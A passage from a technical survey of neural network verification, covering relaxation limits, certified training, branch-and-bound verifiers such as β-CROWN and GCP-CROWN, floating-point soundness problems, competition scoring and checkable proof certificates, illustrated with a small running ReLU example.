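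Relaxing several layers together would solve this example, but not the general problem. If a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%, one can insert so many layers that pass their input through unchanged between the two halves of the network that the relaxation cannot cover both halves at once. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues therefore conclude that the barrier applies to all convex relaxations and recommend using them only as part of a complete method.

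They also show that for every piecewise linear function and input region, some network computes the function in a form that a perfect layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction attaches layers that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range. Still, a well-chosen network could avoid the problem, whereas with single-neuron relaxations no network gives exact bounds even for the larger of two numbers.

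Intervals have stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. However many points there are, for any α below 1 some network with one hidden layer keeps each label the same within a distance α of its point. But once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), intervals can't prove this for any such network. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. Adding layers doesn't remove the limit completely, because when the regions around the points touch, intervals can't prove the property for even three points, whatever the shape of the ReLU network.

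These impossibility results concern exact bounds, or proofs right up to the boundary between labels, so they are consistent with two positive results that allow a small error. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, an earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, guarantees a ReLU network that stays close to the function and whose interval bounds are correct to within that tolerance. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a counterpart for networks that run with rounded numbers. None of these results shows whether training will find a suitable network.

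### Training a network to be verifiable

Networks can be trained to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the expected label has a low score. Training for verifiability computes bounds on the margins in a small region around each training example, then calculates the loss from the worst margins those bounds allow. This value is at least as high as the loss at any input in the region. Reducing it improves the network's worst case and tightens the bounds.

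The running example shows how this changes a network. Let w be the weight of all three hidden neurons in score 1, initially 1. On the unit box, intervals bound the score by 2w, so they can't prove that it stays below 1.25. Training reduces w, because that improves the worst margin. At w = 0.6 the bound is 1.2, so intervals, the simplest method, now prove the label requirement. But score 1 has become 0.6 · max(x1, x2). At (2, 0) it falls from 2 to 1.2, and the network chooses label 2 instead of label 1. If label 1 was right, training has introduced an error. Training has also shrunk the score far more than necessary, since its true maximum on the box is now only 0.6.

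Bounds can widen at each layer, so deeper networks need tighter limits on their weights. If the absolute weights of each neuron add up to 10, an input radius of 0.01 can grow to 10 after three layers. Training keeps the bounds useful by shrinking these sums or by making neurons stable, and either change leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

Training for verifiability made the networks of Salman and colleagues less accurate. With a permitted change of 0.1 per pixel, the digit classifier trained for verifiability mislabels 4.1% of unaltered test images, compared with 3.3% for the one trained against attacks. However, the best linear program can bound the first classifier's error under such changes by 17.2%, compared with 61.6% for the second. Accuracy falls quickly as the permitted change grows, with networks trained for changes of 0.2 and 0.3 mislabeling 15.7% and 39.2% of unaltered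 images.

Training with intervals has usually produced better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though intervals overstate the danger more. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that intervals are still at the core of all recent leading methods. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that gradient training works well only if the bound changes continuously with the weights and is not overly sensitive to them, and that only intervals satisfy both conditions. CROWN's lower slope α, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as u exceeds −l.

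Tighter relaxations might still give more accurate networks if someone solved this optimisation problem. Mao and colleagues suggest training with relaxations that treat several neurons together, but they leave practical algorithms to future work. Both of the 2026 papers on training with teachers instead keep the interval bounds and have the network learn from a second network that was trained against attacks. The bounds have not reduced this second network's accuracy.

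## Branch and bound: splitting until the answer is settled

A relaxation that is too loose on a whole region is usually tighter on part of it. Branch and bound computes bounds on the output, splits the problem if they are too loose to settle the answer, and repeats on each part. Mixed-integer solvers do the same when they try a = 0 and a = 1 for a neuron. Verifiers built for neural networks replace the solver's linear programs with bound propagation on graphics processors, so they can check far more parts in the same time.

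### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Bound: take a subproblem off the list and bound the output on it with a relaxation.
2. Stop if proven: if the bound meets the requirement, this subproblem is finished.
3. Search for a counterexample: otherwise, run the network on promising inputs, such as the one where the relaxation reaches its worst value. If an input breaks the requirement, report "violated" and end the search.
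4. Choose a split: otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and form two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Another option is to cut the range of one input in half.
5. Recurse: put both subproblems on the list and return to step 1. Once the list is empty, report "proven".

In the running example, the linear relaxation gives score 1 an upper bound of 1.5 on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], which proves neither requirement. The bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the network's actual score there is 1, so this is a false alarm. Only h1 can switch, so the verifier splits on it. Score 1 then equals x1 in one half and x2 in the other, and neither exceeds 1, so three bound computations prove both requirements.

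Splitting on neurons always ends. Each split fixes one more neuron, so with k unstable neurons no chain of splits is longer than k, and the search visits at most 2^(k+1) − 1 subproblems. Once every neuron is fixed, one linear program settles the subproblem or shows that no input satisfies the split conditions.

The choice of which neuron to split can greatly change the number of subproblems, though not the answer. In the altered network with the narrow spike, relaxing h1 adds at most 0.5 to the bound on score 1. Relaxing g1, the first neuron of the spike, can add about 25 because its weight is 100, so it makes sense to split g1 first. BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, makes a quick estimate of this kind for every neuron and splits the one with the largest estimated improvement. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and chooses among them by computing the bounds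 that each split would give. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two heuristics on image classifiers. On one network, FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000, and on a deeper one from 205 to 41.

### Carrying the split conditions along

Bound propagation has a gap that the running example doesn't reveal. Suppose score 1 of the altered network must stay at or below 5. The requirement is true, because the score is highest at (0.55, 1), where it is 4. Now take the subproblem in which g1 is active and h1, g2 and g3 are inactive. Score 1 is then

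s1 = x2 + 100(x1 − 0.52).

The inactive state of g2 implies x1 ≤ 0.55, but the backward pass takes the maximum over the whole box, which is 49 at x1 = 1. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove the requirement even though it is true. Splitting with plain CROWN is therefore not complete, and the 2020 method *Fast and Complete* needed a linear programming solver for such cases.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, closes the gap with Lagrange multipliers. Let z be the pre-activation of a neuron that a split has made inactive. For every number β ≥ 0,

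the maximum of s1 over inputs with z ≤ 0 is at most the maximum of s1 − β·z over the whole box.

This holds because −β·z is never negative where z ≤ 0, so adding it can't lower the score at any input the split allows. At inputs the split excludes, z is positive and the term lowers the score. For g2, z = x1 − 0.55. With β = 100, the expression becomes x2 + 3, so the bound falls from 49 to 4, which proves the requirement.

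For an active neuron, the added term is +β·z. For lower bounds, both signs flip. The only change to the backward pass is that at each split neuron it adds β to the coefficient of z or subtracts β from it, then continues as before. This also works in deep layers, where z is not affine in the inputs, because the pass rewrites z in terms of the previous layer, as it does every other term.

The multipliers can also reveal an empty subproblem. If g1 is inactive and g3 is active, x1 would have to be at most 0.52 and at least 0.58. With h1 and g2 inactive, multipliers of β + 100 for g1 and β for g3 give

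s1 ≤ −5 − 0.06·β.

Raising β pushes this bound below any number, which can only happen if no input satisfies the conditions.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient steps and stop at any time. If the bounds on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best values of α and β give the same bound as the linear program with all split conditions. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting on neurons with these bounds is complete.

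The method was tested on three networks that classify small colour photographs, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the results for one of the networks, alongside those of GCP-CROWN, a later cutting-plane method.

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
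| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN, FSB | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The times for the first two methods come from their own papers, so differences in hardware account for part of the gap. Most of it, though, comes from how quickly each method processed branches. The version with linear programs spent more than two seconds on each branch, while β-CROWN processed about 2,000 branches per second.

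If the search stops early, the worst bound among the open and finished subproblems is still valid. Used this way, β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% of the test images on one digit classifier, taking about 21 seconds per image. A semidefinite method, which uses a much tighter relaxation, proved it for only 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

Cutting the box in half along one input narrows the range of every neuron, which may make many of them stable. Splitting a neuron makes only that neuron exact and affects the others indirectly. Splitting inputs is therefore attractive when there are few of them, but halving every side of a box once produces 2^d smaller boxes for d inputs. That is 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and about 10^925 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072.

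Verifiers choose whether to split inputs or neurons to suit the problem. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) left ACAS Xu out of its tests because that benchmark needs input splitting. α,β-CROWN splits neurons on the cifar100 benchmark, whose networks sort colour images into 100 classes. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones, while CORA splits both at the same time.

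Input splitting, unlike neuron splitting, doesn't guarantee an answer, because the neurons eventually run out but a box can always be split again. The relaxation error does shrink with the box, so if a requirement holds with some slack, meaning a gap between the true maximum and the limit, sufficiently small boxes will prove it. If it holds with no slack, the search may never end.

The two running requirements show the difference. If the unit box is divided into squares with side w, the linear relaxation bounds score 1 by 1 + w/2 on the square that contains (1, 1). Proving the label requirement takes a bound below 1.25, so squares with side 0.25 are small enough. Proving the output bound takes a bound of 1, which no positive w achieves, although one split on h1 was enough to prove it.

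### Enumerating the cases exactly with star sets

A verifier can also propagate the entire input region through the network, splitting it at every neuron that switches between active and inactive within the region. The tools nnenum and NNV do this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre, direction vectors, and linear inequalities on the vectors' coefficients. A zonotope has the same form, except that each coefficient varies independently between −1 and 1. The inequalities let a star set represent each split exactly.

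For the running example, the coefficients can be the inputs themselves, with 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. An affine layer changes the centre and the directions but leaves the inequalities alone. At h1 the star splits in two:

- one star with the extra inequality x1 ≥ x2 and h1 = x1 − x2;
- one star with the extra inequality x1 ≤ x2 and h1 = 0.

In the output layer, score 1 equals x1 in one star and x2 in the other, which leads to the same proof as the split on h1. The altered network with the spike would produce eight stars, one for each pattern that occurs in the box.

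The result is the exact set of outputs. Adding the violation to each star as an inequality then gives all the inputs that break the requirement. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV can construct and display this complete set. A counterexample from branch and bound is a single point, so the stars are more useful to engineers who want to know how large the faulty region is.

Exact enumeration splits at every switching neuron, even where a rough bound would have proven the requirement. Both tools therefore start with approximations that take less computation. In the 2025 competition, NNV first ran the network on sample inputs to look for a violation, then tried two over-approximations of increasing precision, and used exact stars only if these failed. Stars can be processed independently, so the work is easy to spread over many processors.

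### Why little slack is expensive

Neuron splitting does finish on requirements without slack, but it may have to visit almost the whole tree. Take 40 copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs in the unit box, and add up their 40 values of score 1. The true maximum of the sum is 40. Each copy has one unstable neuron, and each of these adds 0.5 to the relaxed bound until the verifier splits it, so the first bound is 60. The cost of proving an upper limit on the sum depends on the limit:

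| Limit on the sum | Splits needed on every path | Subproblems at the ends of the paths |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | about a million |
| 45 | 30 | about a billion |
| 40 | 40 | about a trillion |

At 2,000 subproblems per second, checking the limit of 50 takes about 17 minutes, and checking the limit of 40 takes about 35 years. Every row uses the same network. A large number of unstable neurons doesn't prevent verification as long as the slack covers the error they cause. When the requirement is tight, a few dozen unstable neurons whose errors add up are enough to make verification impractical.

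In this example, the inequality h1 ≤ 1 − x2, which made the relaxation exact in the single network, also makes it exact in each copy. With one such inequality per copy, 40 in total, the first bound is already 40 and no split is necessary.

### Cutting planes from a solver and from the search itself

Mixed-integer solvers are good at finding such inequalities, or cuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a general solver sometimes quickly settled problems on which the fastest network verifiers timed out. GCP-CROWN, their extension of β-CROWN, can use any linear inequality that relates pre-activations, outputs and binary variables from any layers. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as each split condition does.

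The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, which runs on ordinary processors with its own branching turned off. Meanwhile, the verifier branches on the graphics processor and collects new cuts as they arrive, without ever waiting for them. If none come, it works exactly like β-CROWN. All cuts concern the original problem, so they remain valid in every subproblem.

With cuts, verifying the network in the table above took about 2,600 branches on average instead of 208,000, and no property timed out. On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN proved 23 of 30 properties, although the paper's text gives 22 in one place. The best tools in the 2021 competition had proven 11. At most 27 can be true, since attacks found counterexamples to the other three.

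On large networks, the solver may not return a single cut before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take the cuts from the search instead. Their method, BICCOS, starts from a subproblem that the verifier has already proven. Suppose the requirement holds whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. A counterexample must then have at least one of them active, which the binary variables express as

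a1 + a3 ≥ 1.

For a proven subproblem with p neurons fixed as active and others fixed as inactive, the cut is

(sum of a over the active ones) − (sum of a over the inactive ones) ≤ p − 1.

This inequality is logically equivalent to a clause in NeuralSAT, but it also tightens the relaxation in subproblems where neither neuron has a fixed state yet, because it restricts the fractional values of a1 and a3. Unlike the solver's cuts, it may exclude inputs that really occur, but only ones for which the requirement is already proven.

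A cut that involves many neurons rarely has any effect. BICCOS therefore tries dropping the neurons with little influence on the proof and keeps the shorter cut if the bound still suffices. It also grows several shallow trees before the main search to collect short cuts.

In principle, these cuts can sometimes be reused for a related query. "If g1 is inactive, g3 is inactive" holds for any requirement on the altered network, as long as the input region doesn't grow. A cut from a proof that score 1 stays below 1 remains valid if the limit rises to 1.25, but not if it drops to 0.9. BICCOS reuses cuts only within one query.

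### Clipping away what is already proven

A bound that fails on the whole box often succeeds on part of it. In the running example, the relaxation gives

s1 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5.

The label requirement fails only if s1 reaches 1.25, which this inequality allows only where x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Every such point has both coordinates at or above 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the box to [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1]. On this smaller box, the relaxation tightens to 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25, which reaches 1.25 only at (1, 1). The network's actual score there is 1, so the proof is complete without a split. The same step doesn't help with the output bound, because a violation would need x1 + x2 > 1, and the smallest box around those points is still the whole unit box.

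*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) calls this relaxed clipping. It takes very little computation because a formula gives the new limits for each input. Split conditions can shrink the box in the same way. When g2 is inactive, the box in the spike example shrinks to x1 ≤ 0.55, and ordinary bound propagation then finds the correct maximum of 4. For neurons in deeper layers, a linear bound on the pre-activation replaces the exact condition.

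The main benefit is tighter bounds on the hidden neurons. Verifiers usually compute these bounds once at the start, because repeating the full calculation for every subproblem takes too long. In one network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, the full calculation could take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored linear bounds on the smaller box took 0.3 seconds.

Complete clipping bounds each selected neuron on the exact region that remains, without enclosing that region in a box. With a single linear constraint, the method has only one multiplier to choose and finds its best value by sorting a short list of candidates. With several constraints, it adjusts the multipliers one after another.

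On benchmarks with few inputs, Clip-and-Verify compared subproblems and total time for the proven properties:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping, applied after each split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys (database networks) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

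Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the lsnc benchmark but cut the running time by only about a quarter, and it made the verifier slower on the nn4sys benchmark. Its advantage was clearest on very hard problems. For a controller of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22, with more than a billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished.

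On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the researchers also ran BICCOS on the same hardware. The numbers are proven properties:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

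Cuts help more on the small networks in oval22, while clipping helps more on the large networks in cifar100. Even when both are used, up to 37 of the cifar100 properties remain undecided.

### Which subproblem to examine next

If a requirement is true, the verifier has to prove every subproblem, so the order matters little unless the bounds improve during the search. Unlike most verifiers, which begin with the subproblems furthest from being proven, GCP-CROWN begins with the closest, because the cuts for the harder ones get stronger while it works.

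If a requirement is false, the search can stop at the first counterexample, so checking the right subproblem early can save nearly all the work. The verifier Oliva (Zhang et al., 2025) ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. It considers how far the bound misses the requirement and how many splits led to the subproblem, since an apparent violation is less likely to be a false alarm after many splits. In the paper's small worked example, Oliva finds a counterexample after five bound computations, compared with seven when subproblems are handled in order of arrival.

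One version of Oliva always picks the highest-ranked subproblem. Another, based on simulated annealing, often accepts lower-ranked ones at first in case the ranking is misleading, then gradually stops doing so. On 690 problems with five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on colour photographs. The gains came mainly on problems where the requirement was violated.

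When a requirement is true, the search can save time by computing fewer bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, observe that the bound usually improves with every split along a path, until at some depth it proves the subproblem. An ordinary search computes a bound at every depth on the way. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once to jump ahead until it proves a subproblem. It then goes back to find the shallowest one it can prove, because a proof at an unnecessarily deep level leaves more neighbouring branches to check. If that subproblem is at depth 20, for example, trying depths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and then repeatedly halving the interval between 16 and 32 takes 10 bounds instead of 20.

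The bound doesn't always improve after a split, because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes afresh and may end up with worse ones. In tests on five networks, the bound never got worse along 97% to 99% of the paths for four of them, but only along 72% for the fifth. Most of these setbacks were brief, so the search still worked. On 500 problems, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most. BMiner follows each path faster but doesn't reduce the number of paths, so the tree for a tight requirement still grows exponentially.

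## Rounding errors, bugs and checkable proofs

The proofs so far concern a mathematical function on the real numbers, but engineers deploy a program that rounds after almost every operation. The verifier is also a program, so it rounds and may contain bugs. A "proven" answer can therefore be wrong about the deployed network even if every theorem behind the method is correct.

### From real numbers to 32-bit arithmetic

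Machine learning libraries normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest such number. The gap between neighbouring numbers is wider for larger numbers. It is about 0.00000012 just above 1 and 8 near 100 million.

The running example finds the larger of two numbers by subtracting x2 and adding it back, and rounding can make the result wrong when x2 is huge in magnitude. At (5, −100,000,000), h1 should be 100,000,005, but the nearest number the program can represent is 100,000,008. Since h3 is 100,000,000, the program returns 8 for score 1 instead of 5. At (2, −100,000,000), h1 rounds down and the program returns 0 instead of 2. It therefore chooses label 2, while the real-valued network chooses label 1. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would correctly prove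 that the network's score 1 is at most 5 when x1 ≤ 5 and x2 ≤ 0, but the program exceeds that limit at the first input.

On the unit box, the program satisfies the output bound, even though the bound leaves no room for error. When x1 = 1, the computed value of 1 − x2 is off by at most 2^−25 (about 0.00000003), and adding x2 back gives a sum so close to 1 that it rounds to 1. Smaller values of x1 can't give a larger result, because rounding preserves order. This argument about rounding is not part of the proof over the real numbers.

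A rough estimate of the rounding error is enough when a requirement holds with slack. When a program adds up n products, in any order, the error is at most about n · 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. On the unit box, this is far less than the label requirement's slack of 0.25. In a deep network, later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones, just as they can widen intervals.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) is 1. Manino and colleagues point out that the ONNX format doesn't prescribe an order, so the same network file can give different outputs on different software and hardware.

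Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this gap in 2021. For a trained network, they searched for inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust even though a permitted change altered the program's label. They also constructed networks whose weights made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* later presented networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and behave differently on different machines. A network can do this with a sum like the one with 100,000,000, whose value depends on the order of the additions. A verifier that correctly bounds the real-valued output can still miss such behaviour.

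### Verifying the program as software

One response is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers for C already model floating-point numbers bit by bit, and engineers use them to find bugs in industrial code. To test these verifiers on neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that implement anything from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains the network code, an input condition and a statement that should never execute.

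The researchers know whether the requirement holds in each program. For functions of one variable, they tried every possible 32-bit input. They built other programs so that the answer was known in advance. For networks taken from VNN-COMP, they relied on the competition's verifiers for the true requirements and reran the counterexamples on the C version for the false ones. In 2 of 208 cases, none of the counterexamples still broke the requirement, so they discarded those cases.

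Eight verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "violated" | Wrongly "proven" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

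On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, many of them involving functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers didn't have. When the researchers supplied that code, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, but CPAChecker and PeSCo made more. PeSCo also produced ten false proofs, which are a more dangerous kind of error than false alarms. Missing code doesn't explain them, because all ten concern plain ReLU networks.

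Size is the bigger obstacle. ESBMC, the best of the tools that made no errors, solved only 38 of the 300 problems about small synthetic ReLU networks and none of the 296 about the competition's networks for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can handle some networks with a million neurons, so for now an engineer has to choose between a proof about the exact program and a proof about a network of useful size.

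The benchmark has also helped developers find bugs. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on these programs because of a faulty algorithm, which its developers noticed only when they ran an earlier edition of NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114.

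### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the result can depend on the machine. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the requirement on the machine where the verifier ran but not on the one that evaluated the results. They had not seen this in earlier years and attribute it to rounding.

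They therefore scored the competition twice. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the requirement on the evaluation machine. The tolerant rule also accepted one that missed by no more than 0.000001. The table shows how many answers of each tool then counted as wrong or unsupported:

| Tool | Strict rule | Tolerant rule | Where the extra cases arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
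| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | cifar100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | metaroom |

The more lenient rule produces more errors because it benefits tools that report a violation at the expense of those that report a proof. Suppose one tool submits a counterexample that narrowly fails on the evaluation machine, and another reports the same requirement as proven. Under the tolerant rule, the counterexample counts and the proof is wrong, although the proof would stand under the strict rule because there would be no valid counterexample. Every additional error in the table is an answer that had counted as proven under the strict rule.

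Neither rule is reliable. In the running example, score 1 is exactly 1 at (1, 0). With a tolerance of 0.000001, this point would count as a violation of "score 1 is at most 1", and a verifier that correctly proved the requirement would be penalized. Under the strict rule, verifiers earned points for false proofs on SoundnessBench, where every requirement is false. α,β-CROWN received credit for violations on all 50 problems, but NeuralSAT also received credit for 12 proofs and CORA for 18.

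Some of these errors have causes other than rounding. SobolBox samples inputs and treats finding no violation as strong evidence that the requirement holds, and its developer describes its "proven" answers as unsound. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its 19 errors on an image benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues suggest searching for counterexamples that work on every platform, which would mean looking for inputs that break the requirement by more than the rounding error instead of stopping at the first violation.

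### Two benchmarks with known answers

Usually nobody knows the right answer to a competition problem, so if all tools wrongly report "proven", the mistake goes unnoticed. Two benchmarks avoid this by using problems whose answers are known in advance.

SoundnessBench, described earlier, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. Its competition version uses a simple network with convolutional and fully connected layers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 requirements, though its team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 and gave 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and gave 18. The results don't show whether bugs or rounding caused the false proofs.

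SAT ReLU translates 3-SAT formulas into networks as described in the section on NP-hardness. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, so half the requirements are false and half are true. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV solved 59, 44 and 18 without a mistake, while SobolBox solved 10 and got 33 wrong.

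NeuralSAT and CORA were perfect on one benchmark but gave false proofs on the other, probably because the two benchmarks test different things. In SAT ReLU, a counterexample consists of zeros and ones, and the network's values there are small whole numbers, which a computer represents exactly. The hard part is searching the combinations of zeros and ones. In SoundnessBench, the hidden counterexamples break the requirement by only a small margin, so a verifier can miss them if its bounds are slightly inaccurate. A verifier that passes either benchmark may still fail on other networks.

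### A complete certificate for the running query

A user can demand evidence for each of a verifier's answers instead of trusting the verifier because it passed tests. The evidence for a violation is the counterexample. For a proof, the verifier can record its search as a tree of case splits and show why no input satisfies the constraints at each leaf. A separate and much simpler program, called a proof checker, then checks this record.

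The evidence for a leaf is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each linear constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its number and adds up the results. If the variables cancel and leave a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1, the constraints contradict each other. The multipliers can't be negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no common solution.

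Here is the whole certificate for the query "score 1 ≥ 1.25" on the unit box. It starts with a lemma. The constraints x2 ≥ 0 and z2 = x2 give z2 ≥ 0, so h2 is active and h2 ≤ z2. The tree then has a single split, on h1, and two leaves:

| Constraint | Multiplier if h1 is inactive | Multiplier if h1 is active |
|---|---|---|
| −s1 ≤ −1.25 (the query) | 1 | 1 |
| s1 − h1 − h2 + h3 ≤ 0 (output layer) | 1 | 1 |
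| −h3 ≤ 0 (ReLU is never negative) | 1 | 1 |
| h2 − z2 ≤ 0 (the lemma) | 1 | 1 |
| z2 − x2 ≤ 0 (hidden layer) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 ≤ 1 (input box) | 1 | 0 |
| h1 ≤ 0 (inactive case) | 1 | – |
| h1 − z1 ≤ 0 (active case) | – | 1 |
| z1 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0 (hidden layer) | 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 (input box) | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 ≤ −0.25 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |

Both sums are contradictions, so no input in the box gives a score of 1.25 or more. The checker must also confirm that the two cases of the split cover every input and that the constraints match the network and the query. It needs one rule about ReLU to check the lemma, which is that a neuron outputs its pre-activation if that pre-activation is never negative. No combination of linear constraints can replace this rule, because ReLU isn't linear.

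Multipliers other than 1 arise when the proof uses a relaxation. A certificate can refute "score 1 ≥ 1.6" without a split by using the upper line of the triangle, h1 − 0.5·z1 ≤ 0.5, with multiplier 1. The constraints z1 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 each get a multiplier of 0.5. The first five rows of the table keep their multiplier of 1, and −1.6 replaces −1.25. The sum is 0 ≤ −0.1. The upper line depends on −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, so these bounds need their own proof.

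### Producing and shrinking proofs

Marabou can produce such proofs. Isac and colleagues describe a slightly different form, in which each leaf stores multipliers only for the equations of the network. These may be negative, because an equation stays true when multiplied by a negative number. In the inactive case of the running query, with e2 = h2 − z2, the combined equation is

h1 − h3 − s1 + e2 + x2 = 0.

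For each variable, the checker substitutes the bound that makes the left side largest: 0 for h1, h3 and e2, 1.25 for s1, and 1 for x2. The left side is then at most −0.25, so it can't be 0.

This form tolerates rounding in the verifier well. If the verifier stores 1.000001 instead of 1 for one multiplier, the variables no longer cancel exactly, but the combined equation is still true and its left side is still at most about −0.25. As long as the checker calculates exactly, an inaccurate multiplier can't create a false contradiction, though it can weaken a real one.

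Marabou stores every lemma it derives in case the proof needs it. In the running example, it could also derive that h3 is inactive, but the certificate doesn't use this because h3 ≥ 0 is enough. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 300,000 lists of multipliers, one for each leaf and lemma. Of 180 problems, 57 ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes.

Isac and colleagues shorten the proofs in two steps. They first trace back from each leaf which lemmas it uses, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest. They then use the slack in each contradiction. The lemma about h2 lowers the upper limit of e2 from 1 to 0, so dropping it would raise the sum of −0.25 by 1 and destroy the contradiction. If the query were "score 1 ≥ 2.5", the sum would be −1.5 and the lemma could go. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first, until the slack runs out. (As printed, it also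 removes a lemma whose effect uses up the slack exactly, which would leave 0 ≤ 0 and no contradiction. A checker would reject the result.)

The table shows averages before and after both steps for the benchmarks with pure ReLU networks:

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | Time to check | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 2.6 s | 87 → 93 s |
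| cora (image classifier) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 0.55 → 0.58 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

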